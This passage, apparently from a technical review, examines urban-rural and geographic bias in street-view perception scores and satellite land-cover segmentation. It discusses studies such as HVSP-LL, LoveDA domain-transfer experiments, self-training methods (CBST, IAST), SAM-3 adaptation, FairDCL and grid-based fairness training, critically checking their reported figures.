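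Uneven sampling often has mundane causes. Amsterdam has its own street pictures and a rule that all districts should get equal treatment, but the centre was still over-sampled. Interviews with six people involved in the work suggest this happened because drivers who meet traffic or a blocked road in the centre come back another day, and the software removes near-duplicates only if they date from the same day. In Johannesburg, Google over-sampled Midrand and Randburg and under-sampled Soweto, while Mapillary, a service to which volunteers upload pictures, did the opposite. Combining sources could reduce some of these imbalances.

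Fan and colleagues studied individual buildings in London. They drew lines of sight from each camera position to walls up to 50 metres away, and removed those that trees or vehicles probably blocked. About 37.6% of buildings had no line of sight left. The distance limit suits a dense city, but in a rural area the method would count a farmhouse 60 metres from the road as unseen even with nothing in the way. Fan and colleagues also cite earlier findings that busy, densely populated and wealthier streets are more likely to have pictures, and that informal settlements may have none because cars can't get in.

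Neither study measures coverage in any rural area, so the evidence for the common claim that street view covers the countryside poorly comes from the older studies they cite. China is a special case because Google and Mapillary have too few pictures of its cities, so *Artifacts of Idiosyncracy in Global Street View Data* leaves them out. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026) assembled a worldwide pool of 29,144 street pictures for *Culturally uneven urban perception in large language models*. They added the Chinese service Baidu as a source but got only 687 pictures from it. If Chinese cities are this hard to include, a worldwide street-view dataset is unlikely to contain many Chinese villages.

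A model can estimate perception scores for roads that have no street-view pictures. *Cross-View Urban Sensing* (2026) trains one on perception labels from a sample of street-view pictures in Singapore, Kuala Lumpur, Jakarta and Manila. The model learns to predict the labels from satellite-based data and other information about the surroundings, then predicts them for the rest of each city's roads. The method works only to the extent that the unphotographed roads resemble the photographed ones, which may be a fair assumption within a city but would be a poor one for a village 100 kilometres away.

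### Learning one city at a time

In *Bridging Geographic Bias in Urban Streetscape Inference via Lifelong Learning*, Zhang (2026) proposes a method for reducing geographic bias. In lifelong learning, a model trains on new data in stages, here one city at a time, without going back over all the earlier data. The usual risk is that the model gets worse at earlier cities as it learns new ones.

The method, HVSP-LL, adds a smaller trainable part to a general image model that stays fixed. This part describes each picture as a mixture of 35 reference patterns in three tiers. Five patterns concern the type of area, such as residential, industrial or green. Nine concern the balance of buildings, plants, sky and road, and 21 concern details such as signs and pedestrians. A final step converts the mixture into seven scores, the six from Place Pulse and one for walkability. Describing pictures by what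 is in the scene is meant to transfer better to other cities than relying on visual patterns peculiar to one city.

As each city arrives, training reduces the sum of three terms:

loss = error on current and stored pictures + 0.6 × equity term + 1.2 × retention term

The equity term adds the model's error on the city where it currently performs worst, plus a penalty for the gap between its best and worst cities. The retention term penalizes the model for changing its earlier predictions on stored pictures. The program stores at most 2,000 pictures, chosen for variety so that a city full of similar streets doesn't crowd out the others.

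Zhang tested the method on 184,000 panoramas from twelve cities, with at least 1,600 raters per city. Three are in the United States (New York, Chicago and San Francisco), three in Europe (London, Paris and Berlin) and three in Asia (Tokyo, Seoul and Singapore). The others are Lagos, Mexico City and São Paulo. After all twelve cities, the method's scores had an average rank correlation with human ratings of 0.834, against 0.773 for the best competing method. Without the equity term, the correlation fell only to 0.819, but the reported gap between cities nearly doubled, from 0.094 to 0.176. The term therefore seems to narrow the gap without reducing average accuracy.

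The size of the remaining gap is unclear. Zhang defines it as the standard deviation of accuracy across cities and reports 0.094, but elsewhere the paper gives a standard deviation of 0.012 and a difference of 0.037 between the best and worst cities. A standard deviation cannot exceed the range, so the 0.094 must measure something else or be a mistake. By both sets of figures, the gap is narrower than a standard model's, which had a standard deviation of 0.035 on the second measure.

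In a harder test, which is also more relevant to villages, the models were trained on nine cities, all in rich countries, and tested on the three left out. The table shows rank correlations in those three cities for the standard model, the strongest competing method there and the new method.

| Method | Lagos | Mexico City | São Paulo |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 (no protection against forgetting) | 0.471 | 0.534 | 0.582 |
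| DualPrompt | 0.659 | 0.701 | 0.728 |
| HVSP-LL | 0.748 | 0.776 | 0.799 |

HVSP-LL is clearly better in all three. Lagos still scores lowest under every method, but the gap between its score and São Paulo's shrinks from 0.111 to 0.051. When all twelve cities were in the training data, the lowest score was 0.819, so local ratings would have raised Lagos's score by at least 0.07, even with a method designed to transfer well.

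The test included no villages. The equity term treats each city as one unit, so a model could do badly in poor outskirts without penalty, and Zhang names inequality within cities as a limitation. The term also needs human ratings to identify the worst-served place, so it can't identify a village with no ratings, however bad that village's scores are. Someone could apply the method to villages by collecting ratings there and treating villages as a separate group, which would take a fairly small change to the program but a lot of fieldwork.

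### Whose rating counts

A perception score is correct only relative to its raters, so the meaning of "accurate" is unclear when they disagree. Suppose 90 city people and 10 villagers compare two village scenes. Of the city people, 54 prefer the first scene, while nine of the villagers prefer the second. The first scene wins by 55 votes to 45. A model that predicts this result is correct by the usual standard, but it agrees with 60% of the city people and 10% of the villagers. Worst-group accuracy would reveal this gap only if the groups were kinds of rater rather than kinds of place.

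How much people disagree is uncertain. Dubey and colleagues collected no demographic information because the earlier four-city project had found that age, gender and location did not drive preferences. That project used pictures from two American and two Austrian cities, so its finding is weak evidence about villages in China. Quintana and colleagues found differences, most often over safety, but only eight when they looked at gender, age, income, education and ethnicity one at a time. With ten questions and six groupings of raters, there could have been up to 300 such comparisons, and chance alone could produce 15 differences at the usual 5% threshold.

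Their comparison of home cities with other cities is more suggestive. The raters didn't know where a picture came from, yet people in Santiago rated their own city lower than the others on every positive quality, by almost half a standard deviation for beauty. People in greater Amsterdam mostly rated theirs higher. But raters from all five places together also rated Amsterdam highest on every positive quality, so its residents may share the general opinion. To show that locals and outsiders disagree, a study would have to compare how both groups rank the same pictures.

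If locals and outsiders disagree, the locals' ratings should surely guide decisions about their own village's street lighting or paths, since they live there. It is less clear whose ratings a programme that compares many villages should use. Quintana and colleagues suggest that people judge places against what they are used to, so Dutch raters may mark down other cities for their cycle lanes. By the same reasoning, people used to bad roads may rate a bad road as acceptable, and a fund that relied on their ratings would give them less money. Outsiders would avoid that error but might mistake an unfamiliar building style for poverty.

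It also depends on the quality being rated. A household survey can check ratings of "wealthy", and the group whose ratings are more accurate should count for more. That may be local people, since what looks wealthy in one city may not in another, as *City-Wide Perceptions of Neighbourhood Quality using Street View Images* (2022) observes in a study of London. Ratings of greenery can also be checked, and *It is not always greener on the other side* measures how far people's impressions differ from the actual amount of vegetation. "Safe" is harder to check because Quintana and colleagues didn't define it, so some raters may have been thinking of crime and others of traffic. There is nothing to check "beautiful" against, so the best a model can do is score each group's view separately and show where they differ. Place Pulse doesn't allow this because nobody recorded which of its raters lived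 in the countryside. Replacing the raters with an AI model wouldn't solve the problem either, since the general-purpose models that Zhao and colleagues tested have a default view closest to European and North American ones.

Villagers might also want to answer different questions, since clean water channels or a road they can use in the rain may matter more to them than liveliness. Zhang accepts that locally chosen qualities may suit under-represented neighbourhoods better than the Place Pulse ones. Zhu, Gu and colleagues (2025) did this in *From Street View Imagery to the Countryside*, with a model for rural China that has its own five dimensions.

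## Land-cover maps: moving a model between districts of three Chinese cities

Land-cover maps are a more direct test of whether models work worse in the countryside, because they don't raise the question of whose opinion counts. In *Segmenting across places* (2022), Zhang and colleagues compared accuracy in urban and rural Chinese districts. Accuracy was slightly higher in rural areas than in urban ones when the districts had supplied training images, but far lower when they had not.

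### The LoveDA dataset

*LoveDA* (Wang, Zheng and colleagues, 2021) presents 5,987 satellite images from Google Earth, all dating from July 2016 and covering 536 square kilometres in Nanjing, Changzhou and Wuhan. Annotators assigned every pixel to one of seven classes: building, road, water, forest, agriculture, barren (bare ground) and background (everything else).

The images come from 18 administrative districts, nine urban and nine rural. Wang and colleagues followed a code from China's National Bureau of Statistics, taking the urban areas from economically developed districts with more than 1,000 people per square kilometre and the rural areas from undeveloped districts. Because the labels apply to whole districts, a field on the edge of an urban district counts as urban.

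The same land-cover class can look quite different in urban and rural districts. In Nanjing, urban buildings stand in neat rows and vary in shape, while rural buildings are simpler and more scattered. Urban roads are wider than rural roads. Water is often a river or lake in urban districts and a pond or ditch in rural ones. Urban farmland fills gaps between buildings, while rural farmland covers large continuous areas.

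Zhang and colleagues used the 12 districts with public labels, six urban and six rural. The labels for the remaining six districts are private so that a server can score competing models against them.

### New images from familiar districts

For the easiest test, Zhang and colleagues shuffled the images from all 12 districts, trained two standard segmentation networks, U-Net and DeepLabV3+, on about 80% of them, and tested the networks on the rest (368 urban images and 473 rural ones). U-Net's mean IoU was 0.639 on the rural images and 0.595 on the urban ones, while DeepLabV3+ scored 0.632 and 0.597.

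Most of this rural advantage comes from forest, on which U-Net scored 0.735 in rural districts and 0.486 in urban ones. Its average over the other six classes was 0.623 for rural images and 0.613 for urban ones. U-Net also scored higher on farmland in rural districts (0.732 against 0.629) but lower on roads (0.530 against 0.594). Zhang and colleagues suggest that large, continuous fields are easier to learn than small ones, and wide roads easier than narrow ones. The mean IoU therefore overstates how well U-Net would map village roads.

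As with the random split in Sri Lanka, shuffling makes the test easier for both groups, because many test images probably lie next to training images. Wang and colleagues kept whole districts apart in their own split.

### Districts the model has not seen

Zhang and colleagues next trained DeepLabV3+ on eight districts and tested it on the other four, two urban (Yuhuatai and Jintan) and two rural (Liuhe and Huangpi). Mean IoU was 0.486 for urban images and 0.364 for rural ones. The table gives the IoU for each class.

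| Class | Rural, training districts | Rural, new districts | Urban, training districts | Urban, new districts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Background | 0.498 | 0.552 | 0.632 | 0.390 |
| Building | 0.477 | 0.454 | 0.539 | 0.576 |
| Road | 0.445 | 0.244 | 0.575 | 0.560 |
| Water | 0.702 | 0.611 | 0.722 | 0.684 |
| Barren | 0.467 | 0.135 | 0.476 | 0.244 |
| Forest | 0.750 | 0.061 | 0.488 | 0.518 |
| Agriculture | 0.761 | 0.491 | 0.477 | 0.431 |
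| Mean | 0.586 | 0.364 | 0.558 | 0.486 |

In the new districts, rural accuracy fell by 0.22 and urban accuracy by 0.07. Forest and roads account for about 90% of the urban lead there. The model mapped rural farmland much less accurately than before, but still better than urban farmland. Its overall score for rural buildings hardly changed, although Zhang and colleagues show one rural scene in which it misses most of the buildings.

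The forest score needs careful interpretation because IoU depends on how common a class is. Suppose a model finds 80% of forest pixels and wrongly marks 5% of all other pixels as forest. If forest covers 30% of a district, then in every 100 pixels the model correctly marks 24 as forest, misses 6 and wrongly adds 3.5, so its IoU is 24/33.5, or 0.72. If forest covers only 1%, the model correctly marks 0.8, misses 0.2 and wrongly adds 4.95, so its IoU is 0.8/5.95, or 0.13. The score drops by more than four-fifths even though the model is equally good at recognising forest in both districts.

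Something like this may have happened in Liuhe and Huangpi. Zhang and colleagues report that forest and background were the classes whose share of rural pixels changed most between the training districts and the new ones. If forest became much rarer, part of the fall in the score comes from using mean IoU, which gives every class equal weight. Forest would count for a seventh of the rural score even if there were hardly any of it. The model may also have confused forest with farmland more often, since the two have similar colours and Wang and colleagues found that models easily mistake one for the other.

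Forest doesn't explain everything, though. Without it, the new urban districts still lead by 0.480 to 0.414.

### Letting a model label its own training images

Self-training is a form of domain adaptation, so it needs images of the new district but no labels. A model trained on labelled districts first predicts the land cover of the new district. The program keeps the predictions with the highest probabilities, treats them as correct labels (called pseudo-labels), and retrains the model on them. It then repeats the process with the retrained model.

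The obvious danger is that easy classes take over. If the program keeps only pixels with a probability above 0.9, it may collect plenty of water and almost no bare ground, and the next version of the model will neglect bare ground even more. Zou, Yu and colleagues (2018), in *Unsupervised Domain Adaptation for Semantic Segmentation via Class-Balanced Self-Training*, proposed a separate cut-off for each class. Their method, CBST, ranks all the pixels that the model assigned to a class by probability, and sets the cut-off so that a fixed share of them pass. The share starts at 20% and rises by 5 percentage points a round, up to 50%. The program then compares the classes for each pixel by calculating

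score for a class = probability of the class / cut-off for the class

and gives the pixel the class with the highest score, provided that score is above 1. Suppose the cut-off is 0.95 for farmland and 0.40 for bare ground, and the model gives a pixel a 0.55 probability of being farmland and 0.42 of being bare ground. The scores are 0.58 and 1.05, so the pixel gets the label "bare ground" even though farmland is more probable. This keeps difficult classes in the training data at the price of some wrong labels.

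CBST uses the same cut-offs for every image, so it takes few pseudo-labels from an image in which most probabilities are low. Mei, Zhu and colleagues (2020) introduced IAST in *Instance Adaptive Self-Training for Unsupervised Domain Adaptation*. IAST adjusts the cut-offs to each image, blending them with those from earlier images to avoid sudden jumps. It also takes fewer pseudo-labels for difficult classes, because those labels are more often wrong. During training, one extra term discourages extreme confidence on pixels that have a pseudo-label, and another pushes the model toward a definite answer on pixels that don't. Both teams developed their methods for street scenes and tested them by adapting models trained on computer-generated images to real photographs.

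Zhang and colleagues applied both methods to the four new districts, with these results for mean IoU:

| Method | Rural | Urban | Urban lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 0.364 | 0.486 | 0.122 |
| CBST | 0.374 | 0.523 | 0.149 |
| IAST | 0.376 | 0.493 | 0.117 |

CBST widened the gap in mean IoU, while IAST narrowed it by 0.005. A change that small could easily be chance, so IAST probably left the gap about the same. Zhang and colleagues nevertheless write that both methods widened the gap on all four of their measures. They are right about some of the other measures. For example, the difference between the worst rural class and the worst urban class grew from 0.183 to 0.345 with CBST and to 0.202 with IAST.

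Neither method lowered the average for rural areas. CBST widened the gap by helping cities more, mainly with bare ground and farmland, but it is still a small improvement by worst-group accuracy. Rural forest did get worse, falling from 0.061 to 0.017 with CBST and to 0.030 with IAST. Self-training is prone to this. If nearly all the pixels a model labels as forest are something else, even its most confident forest labels will be mostly wrong, and training on them reinforces the error.

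The rural gains of about 0.01 are much smaller than the loss of 0.22 from moving to new districts. Labelling a few local images might well help more. LoveDA's annotators needed about 25 hours for each of its 18 areas, not counting checks, and a county government that wanted a reliable map could probably fund that much work.

### From town to country and back

Zhang and colleagues also trained a model on urban images and tested it on rural ones, and did the reverse, using the same 12 districts. Without adaptation, the mean IoU was 0.426 on rural images for the urban-trained model and 0.437 on urban images for the rural-trained model. The two directions therefore look about equally hard, but the classes differ a good deal:

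| Class | Rural images, rural training | Rural images, urban training | Urban images, urban training | Urban images, rural training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Road | 0.450 | 0.315 | 0.579 | 0.408 |
| Water | 0.720 | 0.463 | 0.745 | 0.664 |
| Forest | 0.707 | 0.534 | 0.475 | 0.343 |
| All seven | 0.612 | 0.426 | 0.588 | 0.437 |

There are two ways to read this table. Zhang and colleagues follow one model from its own kind of district to the other. On roads, the urban-trained model drops from 0.579 to 0.315 when it moves to the countryside, while the rural-trained model drops only from 0.450 to 0.408 when it moves to town. They infer that what a model learns about rural roads carries over easily to urban ones. Forest seems to show the opposite, because the urban-trained model does better on rural forest than on urban forest. With CBST its score rises from 0.424 to 0.634, an increase of 50%.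 (The paper gives 33% because it divides by the final score.)

The other way is to keep the test images fixed and compare the models trained on urban and rural images. The urban-trained model scores 0.135 lower than the rural-trained one on rural roads, and the rural-trained model scores 0.171 lower than the urban-trained one on urban roads. Rural roads are hard for every model, which makes the rural-trained model's drop look small when it moves to urban roads. Rural forest is easy for every model, but the rural-trained model still scores 0.173 higher on it than the urban-trained one. Only water keeps its asymmetry. Urban training lowers the score on rural water by 0.257, while rural training lowers the score on urban water by 0.081, perhaps because a model trained on lakes and rivers misses ponds and ditches.

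This second reading seems more useful to anyone deciding what to label, and it implies that local labels help both kinds of place. But every LoveDA district is either wholly urban or wholly rural, so a model that moves from town to country also moves to new districts. Some of its drop in performance may come from that move, although Zhang and colleagues say that only the difference between town and country changes in this test.

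Wang and colleagues' own benchmark largely avoids the problem, because it tests models only on districts that were not used to train them. They trained on either four urban districts or four rural ones, then tested on three other urban and three other rural districts. The table shows mean IoU.

| Training | New urban districts | New rural districts |
|---|---|---|
| Same kind of district | 0.468 | 0.457 |
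| Other kind, no adaptation | 0.313 | 0.317 |
| Other kind, CBST | 0.413 | 0.344 |
| Other kind, IAST | 0.405 | 0.384 |

Training on the other kind of district lowers the score by 0.155 in cities and 0.139 in the countryside, so models trained in villages are at least as bad at mapping cities as models trained in cities are at mapping villages. When labels come mostly from cities, we would expect models to do worse in the countryside even if it is no harder to map.

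Self-training recovered more of the loss in cities than in rural districts. CBST recovered about two-thirds of the loss in cities and a fifth in rural districts, while IAST recovered about 60% and 50%. Wang and colleagues also tried adversarial training, in which a second network is trained to tell the two kinds of district apart and the main model is trained to prevent this. It helped little and often made the results worse. All the adaptation methods they tried lowered accuracy on rural roads. With CBST, it fell from 0.326 to 0.238.

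Self-training does not always favour cities. In Zhang and colleagues' version of the test, CBST raised the score by 0.041 on rural images and 0.032 on urban ones. The results also depend on the share of pseudo-labels that CBST keeps. In Wang and colleagues' urban test, it scored 0.413 when it kept 50%, but 0.368 with 10% and 0.355 with 100%. Choosing the best share requires some labels from the new place, although self-training is meant to work without them.

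### Are rural districts more different from each other?

Zhang and colleagues' explanation for the poor rural results in new districts is that rural districts resemble each other less than urban ones do. They measured this with the proxy A-distance, which Ganin, Ustinova and colleagues (2015) explain in *Domain-Adversarial Training of Neural Networks*. One trains a classifier to tell whether an image comes from the training districts or the new ones, and records how often it is wrong on images kept out of its training:

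distance = 2 × (1 − 2 × error rate)

If the two sets look the same, the classifier can only guess, so its error rate is 0.5 and the distance is 0. A perfect classifier gives a distance of 2. Zhang and colleagues repeated the measurement 30 times with 100 random images from each side. The average distance was 0.26 for urban districts and 0.64 for rural ones, which means the classifier was right about 56% of the time for urban images and 66% for rural ones. A second measure, which compares the distributions of the two sets without a classifier, also gave a larger distance for rural images (0.262 against 0.207).

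The explanation is plausible, and it would matter beyond these cities. If villages vary more than cities do, a rural training set needs labels from more places than an urban one to be equally useful, even if both have the same number of images.

But the evidence for it is weak, because it compares only two distances with two falls in accuracy, and any other difference between the groups would fit them just as well. Repeating the measurement 30 times shows that the result doesn't depend on which images the program drew, but all the draws come from the same districts. The classifier can also use anything that distinguishes the two sets, including how much forest they contain, so a larger distance doesn't necessarily mean that roads or houses look different.

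A bigger difficulty is that the rural result comes from only two districts. LoveDA has 672 images of Huangpi and 320 of Liuhe, so about two-thirds of the images from the new rural districts show Huangpi. The top row of Wang and colleagues' table reports a test on different new districts. They trained on the same eight districts, but used an older network and separate models for urban and rural areas. In that test the urban lead was only 0.011, and the score for rural forest was 0.458, far above 0.061. Much of the large gap therefore seems to come from something particular to Liuhe and Huangpi.

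Distance doesn't seem to explain the weaker rural result. The rural test districts, Liuhe and Huangpi, belong to Nanjing and Wuhan, which both supplied training images, whereas the urban test district of Jintan belongs to Changzhou, which supplied none. If anything, this should have favoured the rural group. Zhang and colleagues tested only one of the 15 possible pairs of the six labelled rural districts. A better experiment would test each of the six rural and six urban districts in turn and report the spread of results.

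The pattern by class is more consistent than the overall gap. Roads and water scored lower in rural districts than in urban ones in three tests: on images from familiar districts, on Zhang and colleagues' new districts, and on Wang and colleagues' new districts with the right kind of training. Farmland scored higher in rural districts in all three. Whether urban or rural districts score higher on average depends largely on forest.

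LoveDA's rural districts also don't represent all of rural China. They belong to three large cities along the Yangtze, and some of their villages may be within commuting distance of a city centre. A mountain village in Guizhou or a herding settlement in Qinghai would probably look less like the training images than Huangpi does, so a model might do worse there, though it might do better on some classes if the land cover is simpler. Zhang and colleagues say that more general conclusions need data from other locations.

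### Results with newer models

The gap in these districts has persisted with a much newer model, SAM-3. This general-purpose segmentation model outlines whatever a short text prompt names, such as "road". In *How Does SAM-3 Adapt?*, Kazakov, Javat and Cakir (2026) trained versions of it on either urban or rural LoveDA images and tested them on the dataset's validation images, which come from the same four districts that Zhang and colleagues used as new ones. All the versions scored higher on the urban images, even those trained on rural ones, and so did SAM-3 before any training on LoveDA.

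Kazakov and colleagues conclude that the urban validation images are easier under their test, which fits the suspicion that Liuhe and Huangpi are hard districts. The result also means that adding rural training images from elsewhere was not enough to remove the gap, at least in these two places. SAM-3's earlier training might also have favoured cities, but the experiment can't separate that from the difficulty of the images.

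They also compared ways of adapting the model. Retraining all 840 million of its parameters on urban images gave the best accuracy on rural images. LoRA, which trains a small add-on with about 4 million parameters, lost the least accuracy in moving from urban to rural images. For mapping villages, accuracy on rural images matters more than the size of the drop, so full retraining seems the better choice for anyone with enough computing power.

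Other recent work also treats urban-to-rural and rural-to-urban transfer as separate tasks, including *CrossEarth-Gate* (2025), which proposes a more efficient way to adapt large satellite-image models. A survey, *Deep Learning Based Domain Adaptation Methods in Remote Sensing* (2025), finds that ST-DASegNet does best from urban to rural, while DeGLGAN does well from rural to urban. A developer who wants to map villages should therefore look at the urban-to-rural results rather than an average of both directions.

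Many papers that use LoveDA don't allow a comparison of urban and rural results. *Toward Stable Semi-Supervised Remote Sensing Segmentation via Co-Guidance and Co-Fusion* (2025) reaches a mean IoU of 0.582 with labels for only one image in 40, compared with 0.459 for a model trained on those labelled images alone. This could help places with few labels, but the paper pools urban and rural images, so the gain for villages is unknown. *SAM-Assisted Remote Sensing Imagery Semantic Segmentation with Object and Boundary Constraints* (2023) uses only LoveDA's urban images, and *Geospatial-Reasoning-Driven Vocabulary-Agnostic Remote Sensing Semantic Segmentation* (2026) tests on 677 urban images from the dataset and no rural ones.

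Reporting urban and rural results separately would take little work, since the dataset already labels every district. Zhang and Chunara do so in their tests of FairDCL, a method that trains a model not to use urban and rural cues.

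## Training a land-cover model to ignore urban and rural cues

FairDCL, short for fair dense representation with contrastive learning, tries to narrow the performance gap between urban and rural images while a model is being trained. It aims to make the model recognise roads by their long, narrow shape, so that it doesn't miss sandy tracks without asphalt or lane markings. Zhang and Chunara first described the method in *Fair contrastive pre-training for geographic images* (2022) and published a revised version in 2024. The method narrowed the gap on images from China and Slovenia, but the gains were small, and the group with worse results may not have been the rural one.

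### Learning from images without land-cover labels

FairDCL changes an early stage of training called contrastive pre-training, which needs no land-cover labels. The program makes two altered versions of each image, for example by turning one grey or shifting its colours. A network called the encoder converts each version into a list of numbers, known as its features. Training rewards the encoder for giving two versions of the same image similar features and for giving different images different ones. The loss for one image is

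L_con = −log [ exp(q·k/τ) / ( exp(q·k/τ) + Σ exp(q·kⱼ/τ) ) ]

q and k are the features of the two versions, each kⱼ is the features of another image, the dot product measures similarity, and τ is a constant that controls how much differences in similarity affect the loss. Suppose there are three other images, q·k/τ is 2, and the other three values, q·kⱼ/τ, are 0. The fraction is then 7.39/10.39, or 0.71, and the loss is 0.34. If all four values were 2, the features wouldn't distinguish the image from the others, and the loss would be 1.39.

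This loss has no term for whether a scene is urban or rural, but the encoder tends to learn the difference because it helps tell images apart. Zhang and Chunara found that, over about 20 passes through the LoveDA data, the features carried more and more information about whether an image came from an urban or rural area.

### Adding a penalty

To counter this, FairDCL attaches a small discriminator network to each of the encoder's four main blocks of layers. Each discriminator receives an image's features and an urban or rural label, which is either the image's real label or one drawn at random. It learns to give real pairings high scores and random pairings low ones. If the features contain no information about whether the image is urban or rural, the discriminator can do no better than chance.

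The discriminator's success therefore gives an estimate of mutual information, a measure of how much the features tell us about the label:

I = average of [−log(1 + e^(−D))] over real pairings − average of [log(1 + e^D)] over random pairings

D is the discriminator's score for a pairing. With uninformative features, its best strategy is to score every pairing 0, which makes I about −1.39. The more the features reveal, the higher I can go. The encoder trains to minimise

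L = L_con + α × (I₁ + I₂ + I₃ + I₄)

where I₁ to I₄ are the estimates for the four blocks and α sets the strength of the penalty. Zhang and Chunara set α to 0.5 in the 2022 version. If α were 0, this would be ordinary contrastive training. In each round, the discriminators update 20 times so that their estimates are reasonably accurate, and then the encoder updates once.

The penalty covers all four blocks because a land-cover model uses features from several of them to produce its map. Earlier blocks capture local detail, such as the texture of a road surface. When Zhang and Chunara penalised only the encoder's final output, the earlier blocks still contained much information about whether an image was urban or rural.

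After pre-training, the encoder stays fixed, and a segmentation network learns to turn its features into a land-cover map. Only this step needs pixel labels. Pre-training needs an urban or rural label for each image, which an administrative map can easily supply. Zhang and Chunara set aside 18% of the LoveDA images for testing, then used 90% of the rest for pre-training and 10% for training the segmentation network.

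### What the penalty achieved

In the published results for LoveDA, the relative gap between urban and rural IoU fell from 0.165 to 0.127. The worse-served group's IoU rose from 0.498 to 0.508, and overall accuracy stayed the same. Zhang and Chunara divide the gap by the lower score, so these figures imply that the better-served group's IoU fell from about 0.580 to 0.573. A little over half of the narrowing therefore came from improvement in the worse-served group, and the rest from a slight decline in the better-served group.

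The Slovenian dataset consists of Sentinel-2 images divided into tiles about 2.6 kilometres wide. A tile counts as urban if its centre lies inside an urban boundary, so an "urban" tile can include a lot of farmland. On this dataset, the gap fell by about half, from 0.150 to 0.076, but scores were low. In the 2022 version, the worse group's IoU was about 0.26 at the end of training, and at that level halving the gap amounts to a difference of only about 0.02 in IoU.

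The gap is an absolute difference, so readers can't tell from it whether urban or rural images scored higher. In the earlier LoveDA test on familiar districts, rural images scored higher, mainly because of forest. Zhang and Chunara also seem to have drawn their test images from the same districts as their training images, so their model may have scored lower on urban images too. If so, FairDCL raised scores on urban images and slightly lowered them on rural ones.

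The 2022 version also reports a test in which a model clearly did worst in the most developed places. On street-view pictures from 21 cities, an ordinary model had an IoU of 0.577 in the cities with the largest economies and 0.617 in those with the smallest. Zhang and Chunara suggest this is because people, vehicles and other objects overlap more in big-city scenes. FairDCL had not narrowed the gap by the end of training.

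The main experiments also barely test under-representation. The LoveDA pre-training set had 5,845 urban tiles and 5,572 rural ones, and the Slovenian data had 1,760 urban and 1,996 rural, so a shortage of images from one group can't explain much of the gap. Zhang and Chunara ran a separate test with unequal shares of urban and rural images, and they describe the method as robust in tests of this kind. A region with almost no rural images would be harder, because the discriminators would have few rural examples to learn from.

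### Rival methods and longer training

Zhang and Chunara compared FairDCL with two other ways to remove urban and rural cues. Gradient reversal trains the encoder to make an urban-rural classifier fail, similar to the adversarial training that Wang and colleagues tried on LoveDA with little success. Domain-independent training draws all the images in each training step from one group. The encoder then never has to distinguish urban images from rural ones, so encoding the difference does little to help it in training.

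The table gives the 2022 results for LoveDA after 1,000 and 5,000 steps of training on labelled images.

| Method | Gap, 1,000 steps | Gap, 5,000 steps | Worst-group IoU, 1,000 steps | Worst-group IoU, 5,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No fairness method | 0.206 | 0.086 | 0.329 | 0.514 |
| Gradient reversal | 0.176 | 0.088 | 0.358 | 0.529 |
| Domain-independent | 0.187 | 0.085 | 0.323 | 0.524 |
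| FairDCL | 0.161 | 0.084 | 0.362 | 0.525 |

FairDCL had the smallest gap of the four after 1,000 steps, but after 5,000 the gaps were nearly equal. Longer training alone cut the gap by 0.120, while FairDCL never cut it by more than 0.045. Anyone who wants a fairer map should probably finish training the ordinary model before trying anything more complicated. On the Slovenian images, FairDCL kept a small advantage after 5,000 steps, with a gap of 0.115 compared with 0.125 for the ordinary model. Gradient reversal widened the gap to 0.167. The published version reports larger benefits, but it is hard to say how much of them would remain after longer training.

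FairDCL removes the cues it targets. Zhang and Chunara trained a simple classifier to guess from an encoder's features whether a LoveDA image was urban or rural. The classifier was least accurate with FairDCL's features, whichever encoder block they came from. If FairDCL removes more of these cues than competing methods and the gap hardly changes, most of the gap probably has other causes, such as narrow roads or small fields that are hard to outline in any setting.

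### When the cue is useful

Zhang and Chunara want to remove only "spurious" features, meaning those that correlate with urban or rural places without defining the land cover. But the penalty applies to any feature the discriminators can use to classify an image as urban or rural. That includes useful features of the land cover itself, because LoveDA's urban districts have more buildings and roads and its rural districts have more farmland.

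Suppose that buildings fill most of the picture in 40% of urban tiles and 5% of rural ones, and that the two kinds are equally common. If the features show that buildings fill most of a tile, they also show that it is urban with a probability of 0.40/0.45, or 89%. The encoder could remove this information only by representing buildings less clearly, which would make the map worse. A very high α would therefore damage the map, and even a moderate one involves some compromise between accuracy and removing urban and rural cues.

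Context can also help a model classify ambiguous pixels. A patch of bare soil is more likely to be a fallow field in the countryside and a building site in town, so a model that can't use the setting would confuse farmland with bare ground more often. The risk should be smaller for a class that is equally common in both settings and only looks different between them. A mean over all classes can hide such losses, so it helps to compare the scores for each class in town and country, with and without the penalty.

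There is some evidence that removing this kind of information can reduce accuracy. *FairRSFM* tests satellite foundation models, large models that learn general features from huge numbers of satellite images and then need only a small add-on for each task. The debiasing method BOLP, which helped on one of the paper's benchmarks and hurt on another, averages the features of each group of places, finds the directions in which these averages differ, and deletes those directions. It hurt on a worldwide land-cover dataset, where it lowered the accuracy of the model Prithvi-EO-2.0 in all six groups, by 2.5 to 5.2 percentage points. *FairRSFM* suggests that the deleted variation may have contained useful information about land cover. The groups are not urban and rural, so the result applies to urban and rural cues only by analogy.

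### Training harder where the map is worst

A different approach keeps the information and gives more weight in training to places where accuracy is low. In *Fairness by "Where"* (2022), Xie, He and colleagues do this without urban or rural labels. They lay a grid over the study area and compare accuracy between its cells. The result depends on where the grid lines fall, so they switch between 24 grids during training, each with two to 25 cells.

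Before each pass through the data, a part of the program called the referee calculates the model's F1 score in every cell. Like IoU, F1 falls both when the model misses pixels and when it wrongly adds them. The referee then sets a learning rate for each cell, which controls how strongly errors there change the model:

cell's rate = initial rate × (cell's shortfall − smallest shortfall) / (largest shortfall − smallest shortfall)

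A cell's shortfall is how far its score falls below an ordinary model's average score, and cells at or above that average get a rate of zero. Suppose the average is 0.57 and four cells score 0.60, 0.55, 0.50 and 0.45. The first has no shortfall, and the others have shortfalls of 0.02, 0.07 and 0.12. The four cells' rates for that round are zero, zero, half the initial rate and the full initial rate, so the second cell gets a rate of zero even though it scored slightly below the average.

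Xie and colleagues tested this on crop maps of about 6,700 square kilometres of California's Central Valley. The overall F1 score hardly changed, from 0.572 to 0.573. To measure how even the accuracy was, they calculated the average distance between a cell's score and the mean for its grid, then added up these averages over the 24 grids. The total fell by about a fifth, from 1.379 to 1.094, or from about 0.057 to 0.046 per grid. Adding a fairness penalty to the loss instead reduced the total only to 1.319. Starting the fairness training without first training an ordinary model lowered the overall F1 score to 0.507.

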